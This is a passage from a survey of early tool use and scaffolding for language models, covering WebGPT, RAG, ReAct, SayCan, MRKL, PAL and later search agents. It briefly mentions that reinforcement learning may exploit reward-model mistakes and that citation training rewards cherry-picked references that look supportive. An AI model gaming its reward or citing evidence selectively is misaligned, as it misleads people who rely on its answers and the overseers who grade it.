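# Early Tool Use and Scaffolding for Language Models, 2021–2022

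## What a language model could not do alone in 2021

In early work on tool use and scaffolding, mostly from 2021 and 2022, researchers connected language models, which are neural networks that predict text, to robots, search engines, calculators and other programs. A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Some researchers retrained the model and others left it unchanged, but all of them wrote software around it that could act on its output.

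The best-known model of the period was GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. It has 175 billion weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to a text. It was trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. In use, it receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it by repeatedly predicting the next token. In an example from *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021), a model given "I went to the" might add "coffee shop".

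A language model can do some tasks, such as translation, just by continuing text. If a prompt contains several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the likeliest continuation is a French translation of that last sentence. This technique, called few-shot prompting, uses a few worked examples in the prompt to set the pattern, without changing the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further and changes its weights for a particular use, typically with thousands of labelled examples or more. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include the reasoning that leads to each answer, and the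 model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers.

A language model on its own can draw only on its weights and its prompt. The weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about later events. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, lists exchange rates, share prices and today's date as examples of what the model therefore lacks. It also mentions private information that a pretrained model can't access, such as a company's client list.

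Karpas and colleagues also listed calculation, since GPT-3 and AI21's own Jurassic-1 could do two-digit sums but not four-digit ones. This seems a different sort of gap, because training can improve a model's arithmetic but cannot put tomorrow's exchange rate into its weights. They accepted that training could help with arithmetic, and doubted only that a language model would ever be as reliable as a pocket calculator from the 1970s.

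A continuation also has no effect on the world unless a person or program acts on it. Brown and colleagues suggested that useful language systems "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They also noted that text alone had given the model no experience of physical things. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a kitchen. Someone has spilled a drink and wants help, and the model suggests a vacuum cleaner. The suggestion sounds reasonable, but it is useless to a robot that has no vacuum cleaner or cannot operate one.

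GPT-3 also had little memory. It could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 English words, and kept nothing from one call to the next. On a longer task, someone had to decide what to carry forward. The survey *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) traces most of the weaknesses of such models to their short context and their need to store everything in a single set of weights.

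### The loop around the model

In this field, a tool is a program outside the model that runs when the model calls it. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts tools by function into perception (a clock, a weather service), action (posting a message, turning a robot) and computation (a calculator). Some tools belong in more than one group. A search engine, for example, computes which documents match and fetches them from the outside world.

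A request for a tool is still only text, and something has to carry it out. That is the job of the scaffold, the software around a language model that writes its prompts, runs its tools, keeps its records and decides when to stop. Most of the systems of 2021 and 2022 share roughly this loop:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt with the task, the available commands and often some worked examples.
2. The model emits text.
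3. The scaffold looks for a command in that text.
4. The scaffold runs the command.
5. The scaffold adds the result to the prompt and goes back to step 2, unless the command was one that ends the task.

In an invented example, a bakery owner wants to know how many days the flour in the storeroom will last. The scaffold accepts three commands: `lookup[...]`, which queries the bakery's database; `calculate[...]`; and `finish[...]`. The set of commands a scaffold accepts is called its action space.

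The first prompt contains the question, a description of the three commands and two solved examples. The model continues it with `lookup[flour in stock]`. The scaffold has to halt the model at this point, because it would otherwise go on to write a plausible stock figure of its own. The scaffold then queries the database and adds the true figure, 1,140 kg, to the prompt. On the second call the model emits `lookup[flour used per day]`, and the database returns 47.5 kg. On the third it emits `calculate[1140 / 47.5]`, and the calculator returns 24. With these results in the prompt, the model emits `finish[24 days]`, and the scaffold stops and displays the answer.

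The model chose what to look up, in what order, and what to do with the results. Neither figure was in its weights, and it did not do the division. If the owner had added an `order[...]` command, the model could have used the same loop to buy flour.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a paper from Princeton and Google, put the loop in the notation of reinforcement learning. The text that comes back after an action is an observation. At step t the model has before it the context

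cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action, and it produces the next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). In the bakery, o₁ is the question, a₁ the first lookup and o₂ the stock figure. The context grows at every step, which is how a model with no memory between calls can pursue a task over several of them. It also means that a long task will eventually overflow the prompt.

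Some systems depart from this pattern. WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system that browses the web, replaced the growing record with a new summary at every step (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). The scaffold wrote this summary, which included the question, the visible part of the current page and some other details, and was the model's only link to its earlier steps. Text that matched no valid command had no effect but still counted towards the maximum number of actions.

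In SayCan, the robot system of Ahn and colleagues, the model rates skills from a fixed list instead of writing its own commands. It gives each skill a probability of being the next step, and the scaffold combines this with the robot's chance of success to choose one. The scaffold then adds that skill to the prompt and repeats the process until the choice is "done".

Other systems hardly loop. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write a program, which a Python interpreter then ran to get the answer. Wu and colleagues used no outside tool. Inspired by crowdsourcing, they had people lay out a chain, a fixed sequence of calls to one model in which the output of one call became part of the prompt of another. In *Socratic Models*, Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022) scripted exchanges of text between models for language, images and sound.

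### Watson, REALM and RAG

Earlier systems had also combined programs to answer questions. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran many programs side by side, some to find candidate answers in stored documents and others to score them. But IBM's engineers had built Watson's parts for answering questions, and it had no general-purpose language model at its centre.

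Two systems of 2020 came closer, and both addressed the problem of knowledge locked in the weights. At Google, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever, a network that picks relevant passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia, together with a language model. During pretraining they hid words in a sentence, and the model had to fill the gaps with the help of the retrieved passages. With x for the input, y for the output and z for a passage, the system computes

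p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x),

summed over the passages. In words, the prediction made with each passage counts in proportion to the probability that the retriever gives that passage. (In practice the sum runs over only the few most probable ones.) When a passage makes the correct word more likely than the weighted average does, training raises the retriever's score for it, and otherwise lowers it. So nobody has to label which passages are useful.

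In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an existing retriever and an existing text generator together. Their system, RAG, searched 21 million passages of about 100 words each from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Swapping in a newer index would update the information RAG could draw on. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits RAG with popularising the approach.

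REALM and RAG search automatically for every input, using the input itself as the query, and the model cannot search again if the first passages are useless. Wang and colleagues remark that this kind of retrieval can be seen as tool use, though that fits poorly with their own definition, which requires the model to generate the call. Nakano and colleagues drew a different contrast with their own work. REALM and RAG had focused on finding better documents for a given query, while WebGPT left that to Microsoft's Bing and focused on using a search engine well.

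### Fine-tuned and frozen models

The loop works only if the model writes commands that the scaffold can read. Nakano and colleagues thought the model needed training to do this, since a model pretrained on ordinary text would not have learned the format of valid commands. They recorded people answering questions with the text browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the recordings. According to *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), Google similarly used labelled interactions with crowd workers to teach its conversational model LaMDA to send queries to a calculator, a translator and a retrieval system. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues also trained their model to call tools, but they needed only a handful of human demonstrations for each tool because the model generated the rest of its training examples.

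The alternative is to show the format in the prompt of a frozen model, one whose weights stay unchanged. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, gave GPT-3 one example of a household task with its steps and had it write the steps for another task. The simulated household accepted only certain actions, so a second frozen model picked the permitted action closest in meaning to each step. Yao and colleagues put up to six complete examples, including commands and observations, in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. So a model could use the format without being trained on it, at least when it was three times the size of GPT-3 and had three commands to choose from.

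Fine-tuning and prompting both have drawbacks. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model of more than 100 billion weights is expensive, sometimes prohibitively, and may make it less general. Karpas and colleagues write that teaching a new task to a model already tuned on many others means retraining it on all the tasks. Prompting avoids retraining, but the examples take up space in a short context, and the model has to process them again at every call.

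The table gives the main systems in order of first publication.

| System | What was added | Did the weights change? | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chains, October 2021 (Wu and colleagues) | A sequence of prompts that users could edit | No | An internal Google model |
| WebGPT, December 2021 (Nakano and colleagues) | A text-based web browser with Bing search | Yes | GPT-3, in three sizes |
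| Zero-shot planners, January 2022 (Huang and colleagues) | A second model that matches steps to permitted actions | No | GPT-3 and Codex |
| LaMDA, January 2022 (*Deanthropomorphising NLP*) | Calculator, translator, information retrieval | Yes | LaMDA |
| SayCan, April 2022 (Ahn and colleagues) | A robot's skills, with estimates of their success | No for the planner; the robot's skills were trained | PaLM, 540 billion weights |
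| Socratic Models, April 2022 (Zeng and colleagues) | Image and audio models, exchanging text | No | GPT-3 |
| MRKL, May 2022 (Karpas and colleagues) | A router and expert modules, such as a calculator | No for the base model; a trained prompt was added | Jurassic-1 |
| ReAct, October 2022 (Yao and colleagues) | Wikipedia search; text-based game and shopping environments | No in the main experiments | PaLM, 540 billion weights |
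| PAL, November 2022 (Gao and colleagues) | A Python interpreter | No | Codex |
| Toolformer, February 2023 (Schick and colleagues) | Calculator, question-answering system, search engine, translator, calendar | Yes | GPT-J |

WebGPT, LaMDA and Toolformer learned to use tools through training. Retellings often say the same of SayCan's planner, the models in Socratic Models and the prompted version of ReAct, but these did not learn in that sense, because their weights did not change. Yao and colleagues drew a similar distinction in the ReAct paper. One of their comparison systems was prompted to act without writing out any reasoning, and they called it only loosely similar to WebGPT, which relied on imitation and reinforcement learning.

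Some entries need qualifying. In SayCan, only the language model was frozen. Ahn and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning to train the robot's skills and the estimates of whether each skill would succeed. ReAct also fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs as a side experiment. MRKL falls between frozen and fine-tuned. For its calculator, Karpas and colleagues used prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged but trains a short string of artificial tokens, ten in this case, to place in front of the input.

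"Frozen" also means only that a system's builders did not train the model further; it may have been fine-tuned before they used it. PAL used Codex unchanged, but Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on program code. Ahn and colleagues tried FLAN, a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, as an alternative planner without training it further.

Whether a model was frozen or trained to use a tool affects what a comparison can show. If a frozen model does better with a scaffold than without one, the improvement must come from what the scaffold supplied, such as tools, worked examples or extra calls. WebGPT was trained to use its browser, so comparing it with plain GPT-3 mixes the effect of the browser with that of the training. The distinction also matters for risk, because anyone able to send prompts to a frozen model could build a scaffold for it without access to its weights.

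## Letting a model search the web

Most of the questions for WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing version of GPT-3, came from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations on almost any topic. A good answer takes about a paragraph, and there is no answer key, so Nakano and colleagues measured success mainly by asking people which of two answers they preferred.

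### WebGPT's browser

The scaffold turned every web page into plain text, with a number for each link and a written description in place of each image. It removed search results from Reddit and Quora so that the model couldn't copy an existing answer, and it blocked pages that shared a run of ten words with the question. The model had these commands:

| Command | What the scaffold did |
|---|---|
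| Search | Sent the query to Bing and displayed the results |
| Clicked on link | Opened the link with the given number |
| Find in page | Scrolled to the next occurrence of a text |
| Quote | Saved a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moved one, two or three steps |
| Top, Back | Went to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stopped browsing and moved on to the answer |
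| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Stopped without an answer |

No command let the model fill in a form or edit a page, which Nakano and colleagues counted as a safeguard.

Every call started from a new summary, so the prompt no longer contained a page's text once the model left that page. The model therefore had to quote whatever the answer would need. The scaffold checked that the quoted passage was on the page, then saved it with the page's title and domain.

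Browsing stopped when the model issued an end command, ran out of actions (100 in the tests), or had saved quotes up to a maximum length. If the model had saved at least one quote and had not dismissed the question, the answering phase began. The scaffold gave the model a final prompt containing only the question and the numbered quotes, and the model wrote its answer from those. For one randomly chosen question, about why some words count as "bad", the largest model collected five quotes from three websites and cited two of them.

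### Demonstrations, comparisons and repeated attempts

GPT-3 learned to browse by copying paid contractors, who used a graphical version of the same browser. They produced about 6,000 demonstrations, which took roughly 15 minutes each. Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a contractor read two answers to the same question, with their references, and chose the better one. Each comparison took roughly ten minutes. The demonstrations and comparisons together took some 5,000 hours, and five people did about half of the work.

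The first stage of training, behaviour cloning, used the demonstrations. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict the command that the person had issued at each step. The second stage used the comparisons to train a reward model, a copy of the cloned model that outputs a score r for an answer and its references instead of text. The scores predict which of two answers a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

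If A scores one point more than B, for instance, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%.

Nakano and colleagues then tried two ways of using the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cloned model browsed and answered, the reward model scored the result, and training adjusted the weights to raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the cloned model. In best-of-n sampling, the system made n attempts at the question and kept the highest-scoring answer, without changing any weights.

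Best-of-n sampling worked better than reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time, and preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-learning model to one from the cloned model 58% of the time. Using both methods gave little benefit over sampling alone. Nakano and colleagues suggested that sampling did better because it uses more computation on each question and lets the system visit many more websites, then judge which were useful. They also suggested that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied and is more likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model. For their main tests, they combined cloning with sampling and omitted reinforcement learning, using 4 attempts for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

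A 68% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.75 points in the formula above. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by only about 0.13, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 0.09.

### How much of this was search?

WebGPT combined a browser, training on human behaviour, a model of human preferences and up to 64 attempts per question. Its headline results mostly do not separate the effects of these components.

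People preferred the largest model's answers to its demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The demonstrators had used the same browser, so one can learn very little from this result about the value of having one. Nakano and colleagues took it as evidence that the human comparisons were essential, because a model that only imitates people should not beat them, though they allowed that such a model might do so by being less erratic. The 68% result supports their interpretation. If preferences combine as the reward model's formula assumes, the two figures imply that people would have preferred a single answer from the cloned model to a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time.

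The comparison with Reddit was less rigorous. New judges, given minimal instructions, preferred WebGPT's answers to the forum's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. WebGPT's references had been removed so that judges could not easily identify its answers. But the comparison favored WebGPT, partly because many questions on the forum attract only a few careless answers. Nakano and colleagues gave this result less weight than the comparison with the demonstrators' answers.

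TruthfulQA is a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions under one of its two prompts. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures at every size, though worse than people. People graded WebGPT's answers, while an automatic grader scored GPT-3's, and the two systems also differed in training and sampling.

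The cleanest test of search is in an appendix. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset of quiz questions with short answers, and it got 58.7% right. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same task but also gave it the output of the cloned WebGPT model, the score rose to 69.5%. On the questions that overlapped least with the dataset's training questions, it rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. The experiment used no reward model and only one attempt per question, which leaves the browser and the training in how to use it to explain the overall gain of about 11 points. The experiment cannot separate their effects.

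*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) suggests that WebGPT's training in how to search mattered a good deal. The study compared the passages WebGPT had collected for ELI5 questions with the results of a plain Bing search that used the question as its query. WebGPT's passages contained enough information to answer the question in 85% of cases, compared with 45% for the Bing results and 50% for passages collected by human demonstrators.

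### References as an aid to checking facts

Nakano and colleagues required references mainly to make the answers easier to judge. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and a lot of time, but anyone can read a quoted passage and see whether it supports the claim. The contractors did no research and counted a claim as supported if it was common knowledge or if a reliable reference backed it. Even so, two contractors agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

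This training rewards answers that look well supported, which may not be true. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that it encourages cherry-picking, because a reference that convinces the contractor earns a high score even if it misrepresents the evidence as a whole. They proposed training models to find evidence on both sides of a claim, as in a debate.

Some of WebGPT's sources were unreliable. Asked a TruthfulQA question about dreams and wishes, it stated that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspected that the ELI5 questions had not prepared the model for trick questions. They also wrote a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. One believing question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The believing questions seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, though the sample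 was too small to be sure.

References can also make readers too trusting. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made its answers look authoritative, and people are known to rely too much on automated advice. An error in a well-referenced paragraph may therefore do more harm than one in a paragraph without references. Nakano and colleagues raised this concern but did not measure the effect.

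DeepMind's GopherCite shows that a quote can support an answer that isn't true. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to follow each answer with a quote. The scaffold sent the user's question straight to Google and could restrict the model's output so that every quote matched its source exactly. On two small test sets, human raters judged 80% of the answers to 115 factual questions and 67% of the answers to 121 ELI5 questions both plausible and supported by the quote. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. But on TruthfulQA, raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, and only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you,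 for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A correct answer would have been hard to support with a quote, since few web pages state that energy drinks don't give people wings.

Repeated sampling also improved GopherCite's answers. On the factual questions, the first answer from the model without reinforcement learning passed 50% of the time, and the best of 64 answers passed 80% of the time.

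Google's LaMDA, which has 137 billion weights, searched after drafting a reply. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained it to check the draft by emitting either a query, marked "TS" for "toolset", or a final reply, marked "User". It could send several queries, up to a limit, before replying. The scaffold passed each query to the calculator, translator and search system at once, and any tool that could not parse the query returned nothing. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search returns 35, and the model corrects the reply. The training data came from crowdworkers who looked up the model's claims with the same tools and rewrote its replies, over some 40,000 turns of conversation. After this training, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the world, well below what crowdworkers achieved with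 the tools. LaMDA cited web addresses rather than passages, which, as Menick and colleagues pointed out, leaves the checking to the user.

### Google results in the prompt of a frozen model

WebGPT, GopherCite and LaMDA all needed human labels and fine-tuning. In March 2022 another DeepMind group tested how far Gopher could get without either. Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, left the model frozen and put search results in its prompt. The procedure had five steps:

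1. The scaffold sends the question, word for word, to Google and downloads the top 20 pages.
2. It cuts the pages into paragraphs of six sentences and keeps the 50 whose wording best matches the question.
3. For each paragraph, it writes a prompt with 15 worked examples, each made up of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by the paragraph and the new question.
4. The model writes four answers for each paragraph, 200 in all. (For true-or-false and similar questions it instead gives a probability to each option.)
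5. The scaffold scores the candidates and keeps the best.

The simplest score was p(a | q, p), the probability the model assigned to answer a when given question q and paragraph p. It became less reliable as the number of paragraphs grew, perhaps because the model favoured any answer it could copy from the text. A better method multiplied several probabilities, including p(q | a, p), the probability of the question given the answer and the paragraph. A smaller frozen model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the extra probabilities. Lazaridou and colleagues fitted only how much each probability counted, using a tenth of the data.

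The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four datasets. Natural Questions contains real search queries, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that need several facts, and FEVER contains claims to verify. For the first two datasets, the model without search also produced 200 answers, and the scaffold kept the most probable one. In the last column, the model received passages the dataset's makers had marked as correct instead of Google's results.

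| Dataset | No search | Google, simple score | Google, combined score | Correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

The model was frozen, so training cannot explain these gains, but the effects of search and repeated sampling are hard to separate. With one paragraph and one answer, Google search raised the score on Natural Questions only from 21.7% to 23.1%. With 50 paragraphs and 200 answers, search added about 7 points, and better scoring of the answers added nearly 6 more. A single search result is often useless, and extra attempts give the system a chance to find a good one.

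Lazaridou and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. With search, the 7-billion-parameter model beat the 280-billion-parameter model without search on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, a 1-billion-parameter model with search also beat it, and the 7-billion model needed only five paragraphs to do so. They concluded that "searching the Internet is worth more than 273 billion parameters". That holds for questions whose answer the model can copy from a paragraph. On FEVER and StrategyQA, which require more reasoning, the smaller models were close to guessing without search, and search did little for any model below 7 billion parameters.

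Search also helped with recent events, but only slightly. Gopher's training data ended in November 2020. On 80 questions about 2021 and later, searching Google raised its score from 15.8% to 22.4%, a difference of about five questions. Lazaridou and colleagues suspected that outdated facts in the weights interfered with the current ones in the prompt.

The frozen model scored well below specialised, fine-tuned systems, the best of which reached 51.4% on Natural Questions. One weakness was that the scaffold searched only once, using the whole question as the query. The 50 paragraphs included the right answer 85% of the time for Natural Questions, but only 55.5% of the time for HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asks how a certain woman's mother was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A person would look up the mother and the emperor separately. Lazaridou and colleagues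 thought that systems that learn to search, as WebGPT did, could do better on such questions.

### Search agents in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since gone back to training models to search, but with far fewer human demonstrations. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that browses the web for many steps and writes a report with links to its sources. It learned to search, click and scroll through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, whereas WebGPT learned these skills by imitating people. A second model graded its responses against a known answer or a list of criteria, depending on the task. It answered 86% of questions about people correctly, compared with 55% for OpenAI's earlier model o1. The two systems had different underlying models, so search does not account for the whole difference. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* still presents citations as the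 way for readers to verify the output.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler recipe in full. The prompt instructs the model to reason and, if it lacks some fact, to write a query between two markers. The scaffold runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts three passages and lets the model continue. Training uses no demonstrations or reward model, and the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Training skips the inserted passages because the model did not write them. When they were included, the average score over seven datasets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

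Their experiments also come close to the comparison that WebGPT lacked. A model with 7 billion weights scored 18.1% with neither search nor training. One automatic search per question, with no training, raised the score to 30.4%, and reinforcement learning without search raised it to 27.6%. Search and reinforcement learning together raised it to 43.1%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. In a model with 3 billion weights, the joint gain was smaller than the sum. Prompting the untrained 7-billion model to write its own queries gave at most 23.9%, so at this size, at least, choosing what to search for beat a single automatic search only after training. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, likewise used reinforcement learning and gave the model no examples of reasoning to imitate.

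Much of the work in 2026 concerns which environments and questions to use for training such agents. Training on the live web is unstable because the web changes daily, so *LiteResearcher* (2026) uses an isolated imitation of it. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trains an agent on a fixed snapshot of the web, then tests it with live search. Its scaffold follows ReAct, which used a frozen model to search Wikipedia in 2022.

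Demonstrations are still used, but models now produce many of them. Wang's *DeepResearch-9K* (2026) provides 9,000 questions with checkable answers, along with records of how an existing search agent tackled them. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent with 8 billion weights using only stored examples and preferences, because reinforcement learning with live searches is expensive. *SearchMaster* (2026) trains agents through self-play, but the supply of questions that need several searches is still an obstacle. According to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), research groups use such different set-ups that it is hard to identify which parts of the training improve performance.

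## Handing arithmetic and code to other programs

A search engine gives a model facts it lacks, while a calculator or code interpreter takes over work that the model could attempt itself but often gets wrong. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, with worked examples in its prompt, correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, about 80% of three-digit ones, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. It correctly answered only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications.

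A pocket calculator doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, but it can't read a word problem. Researchers therefore had the language model turn the words into something formal, such as an expression or a short program, and had another program compute the result.

### The calculator in GSM8K

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of this. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on solutions to these problems. Contractors wrote the solutions in ordinary English, then hard-coded rules and another fine-tuned model added a note to each calculation, so that a solution about baking read `4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies`.

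The models learned to produce these notes like any other text. During testing, when a model wrote the start of a note, such as `<<4*2=`, the scaffold evaluated the expression in Python and overwrote the model's next tokens with the result. If the expression caused an error or took too long, the model generated the number itself.

Cobbe and colleagues trained all their models this way, so their results don't show how much the calculator helped. Writing out the steps did help a model with 6 billion weights, which solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote a full solution and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ weights, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80%.

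### MRKL's router and experts

MRKL, pronounced "miracle", was a more general plan for dividing the work. A router, itself a neural network, sends each input to the most suitable module, which Karpas and colleagues called an expert. Some experts are smaller, specialised language models, and others are ordinary programs, such as a currency converter or a database query. An expert's output can be the final answer or the input to another expert. If no expert fits, the router sends the input to the general language model. Adding an expert requires retraining only the router, which takes little compute.

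AI21 Labs built a system called Jurassic-X on this plan, but the published experiments test only whether a model can extract the right numbers and operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. Karpas and colleagues left the choice between experts for a separate discussion and reported no test of the fallback.

The system used a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion weights. Prompt-tuning leaves the model frozen, so the system learned only a prefix of ten artificial tokens.

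For the first experiment, Karpas and colleagues trained the prefix on just 40 one-digit sums. Jurassic-X then scored 100% on additions of every length up to nine digits. They compared this with GPT-3, whose accuracy fell to 9.3% at five digits. But GPT-3 had to work out the sum itself, while Jurassic-X only had to copy two numbers into a calculator, which is little harder with nine digits than with one. The comparison is a good argument for using a calculator, but not for training the prefix. In an appendix, ten ordinary examples in the prompt, with no training, also gave 100% at every length.

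When numbers were written as words, the ordinary prompt scored 62% on four-digit numbers and zero on nine-digit ones, while a trained prefix never fell below 95%. A prefix trained only on digits scored just 15.6% on numbers written as words, though one trained on words scored 98.7% on digits. After training on single operations, the system correctly answered only about 1% of questions that combined them, such as "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". The calculator did all the arithmetic, so all these errors came from giving it the wrong numbers or operations.

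Simple addition is no longer much of a reason to give a language model a calculator. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for arithmetic, and they got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right without one.

### Reasoning written as Python

A calculator handles one expression at a time. In November 2022, two groups had a frozen model write a whole program instead. A group at Carnegie Mellon University published PAL, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) followed shortly afterwards with *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both groups mainly used Codex, OpenAI's model for code.

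Gao and colleagues introduced PAL with a problem about a bakery that bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves are left? With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that the bakers had sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves, and so had 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 left. As a Python program, the solution looks like this:

```
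loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter runs it and returns 74, the correct answer.

The arithmetic in the written solution is correct, however. The model subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them, and a program with the same minus sign would also have returned 62. Another of Gao and colleagues' examples better supports using an interpreter. Asked for the price of a $140 bag after a 5% discount, the model took 95% of 140 and correctly answered $133. For a bag priced at $3,921,772.0722, it again took 95%, but answered about $3,730,654 instead of $3,725,683.

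PAL's prompts contained a few problems, each followed by a program but no answer. The table gives the percentage of problems Codex solved with three kinds of prompt.

| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-HARD (GSM8K with larger numbers) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 69.9 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| Working out dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
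| Questions about a table of penguins | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Counting objects of one kind in a list | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

Gao and colleagues made GSM-HARD by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. They compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions before and after the change and found it nearly identical in 16 of them, which suggests that arithmetic was the main difficulty.

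But GSM-HARD favours PAL. For most of the new answers, Gao and colleagues took programs that PAL had written for the original questions, kept those that had given the right answer, and reran them with the larger numbers. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no errors. Still, any program that had been right by luck would have put a wrong answer in the key, and PAL was especially likely to give that same wrong answer. Some of the questions also stopped making sense, such as one about a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 9,318,738 are red.

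On the original GSM8K, PAL's lead over chain of thought was smaller, at 6.4 points. It shrank to 2.4 points when each method used the most common of 40 answers, with PAL scoring 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%. Starting from chain of thought, voting added nearly twice as many points as switching to an interpreter. Voting also took PAL past 80% without any training on the problems, a score Cobbe and colleagues had thought would require an enormous model.

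Program of Thoughts scored 71.6% on GSM8K, about the same as PAL. It improved most over chain of thought on financial questions, where the numbers often run to millions. On FinQA, a set of questions about text and tables from financial documents, it scored 64.5%, compared with 40.4% for chain of thought. With GPT-4, a much better model, it still led chain of thought by 74.0% to 58.2% on FinQA, but only by 97.2% to 92.0% on GSM8K.

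A program can also express calculations that are awkward to write in prose. Chen and colleagues give the example of repeating an addition 50 times. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting all 50 right, but it could instead write a loop in a few lines of Python. To solve equations, the model could write down the unknowns and call SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

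Some problems needed further reasoning in words after the program ran. In one, the program calculated that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer had to be a time of day. The scaffold put the program's result into a second prompt so that the model could convert it to a time and choose among the options.

### Why the programs helped

PAL added an interpreter and also changed the form in which the model wrote its reasoning. Several experiments help separate the effects of these two changes.

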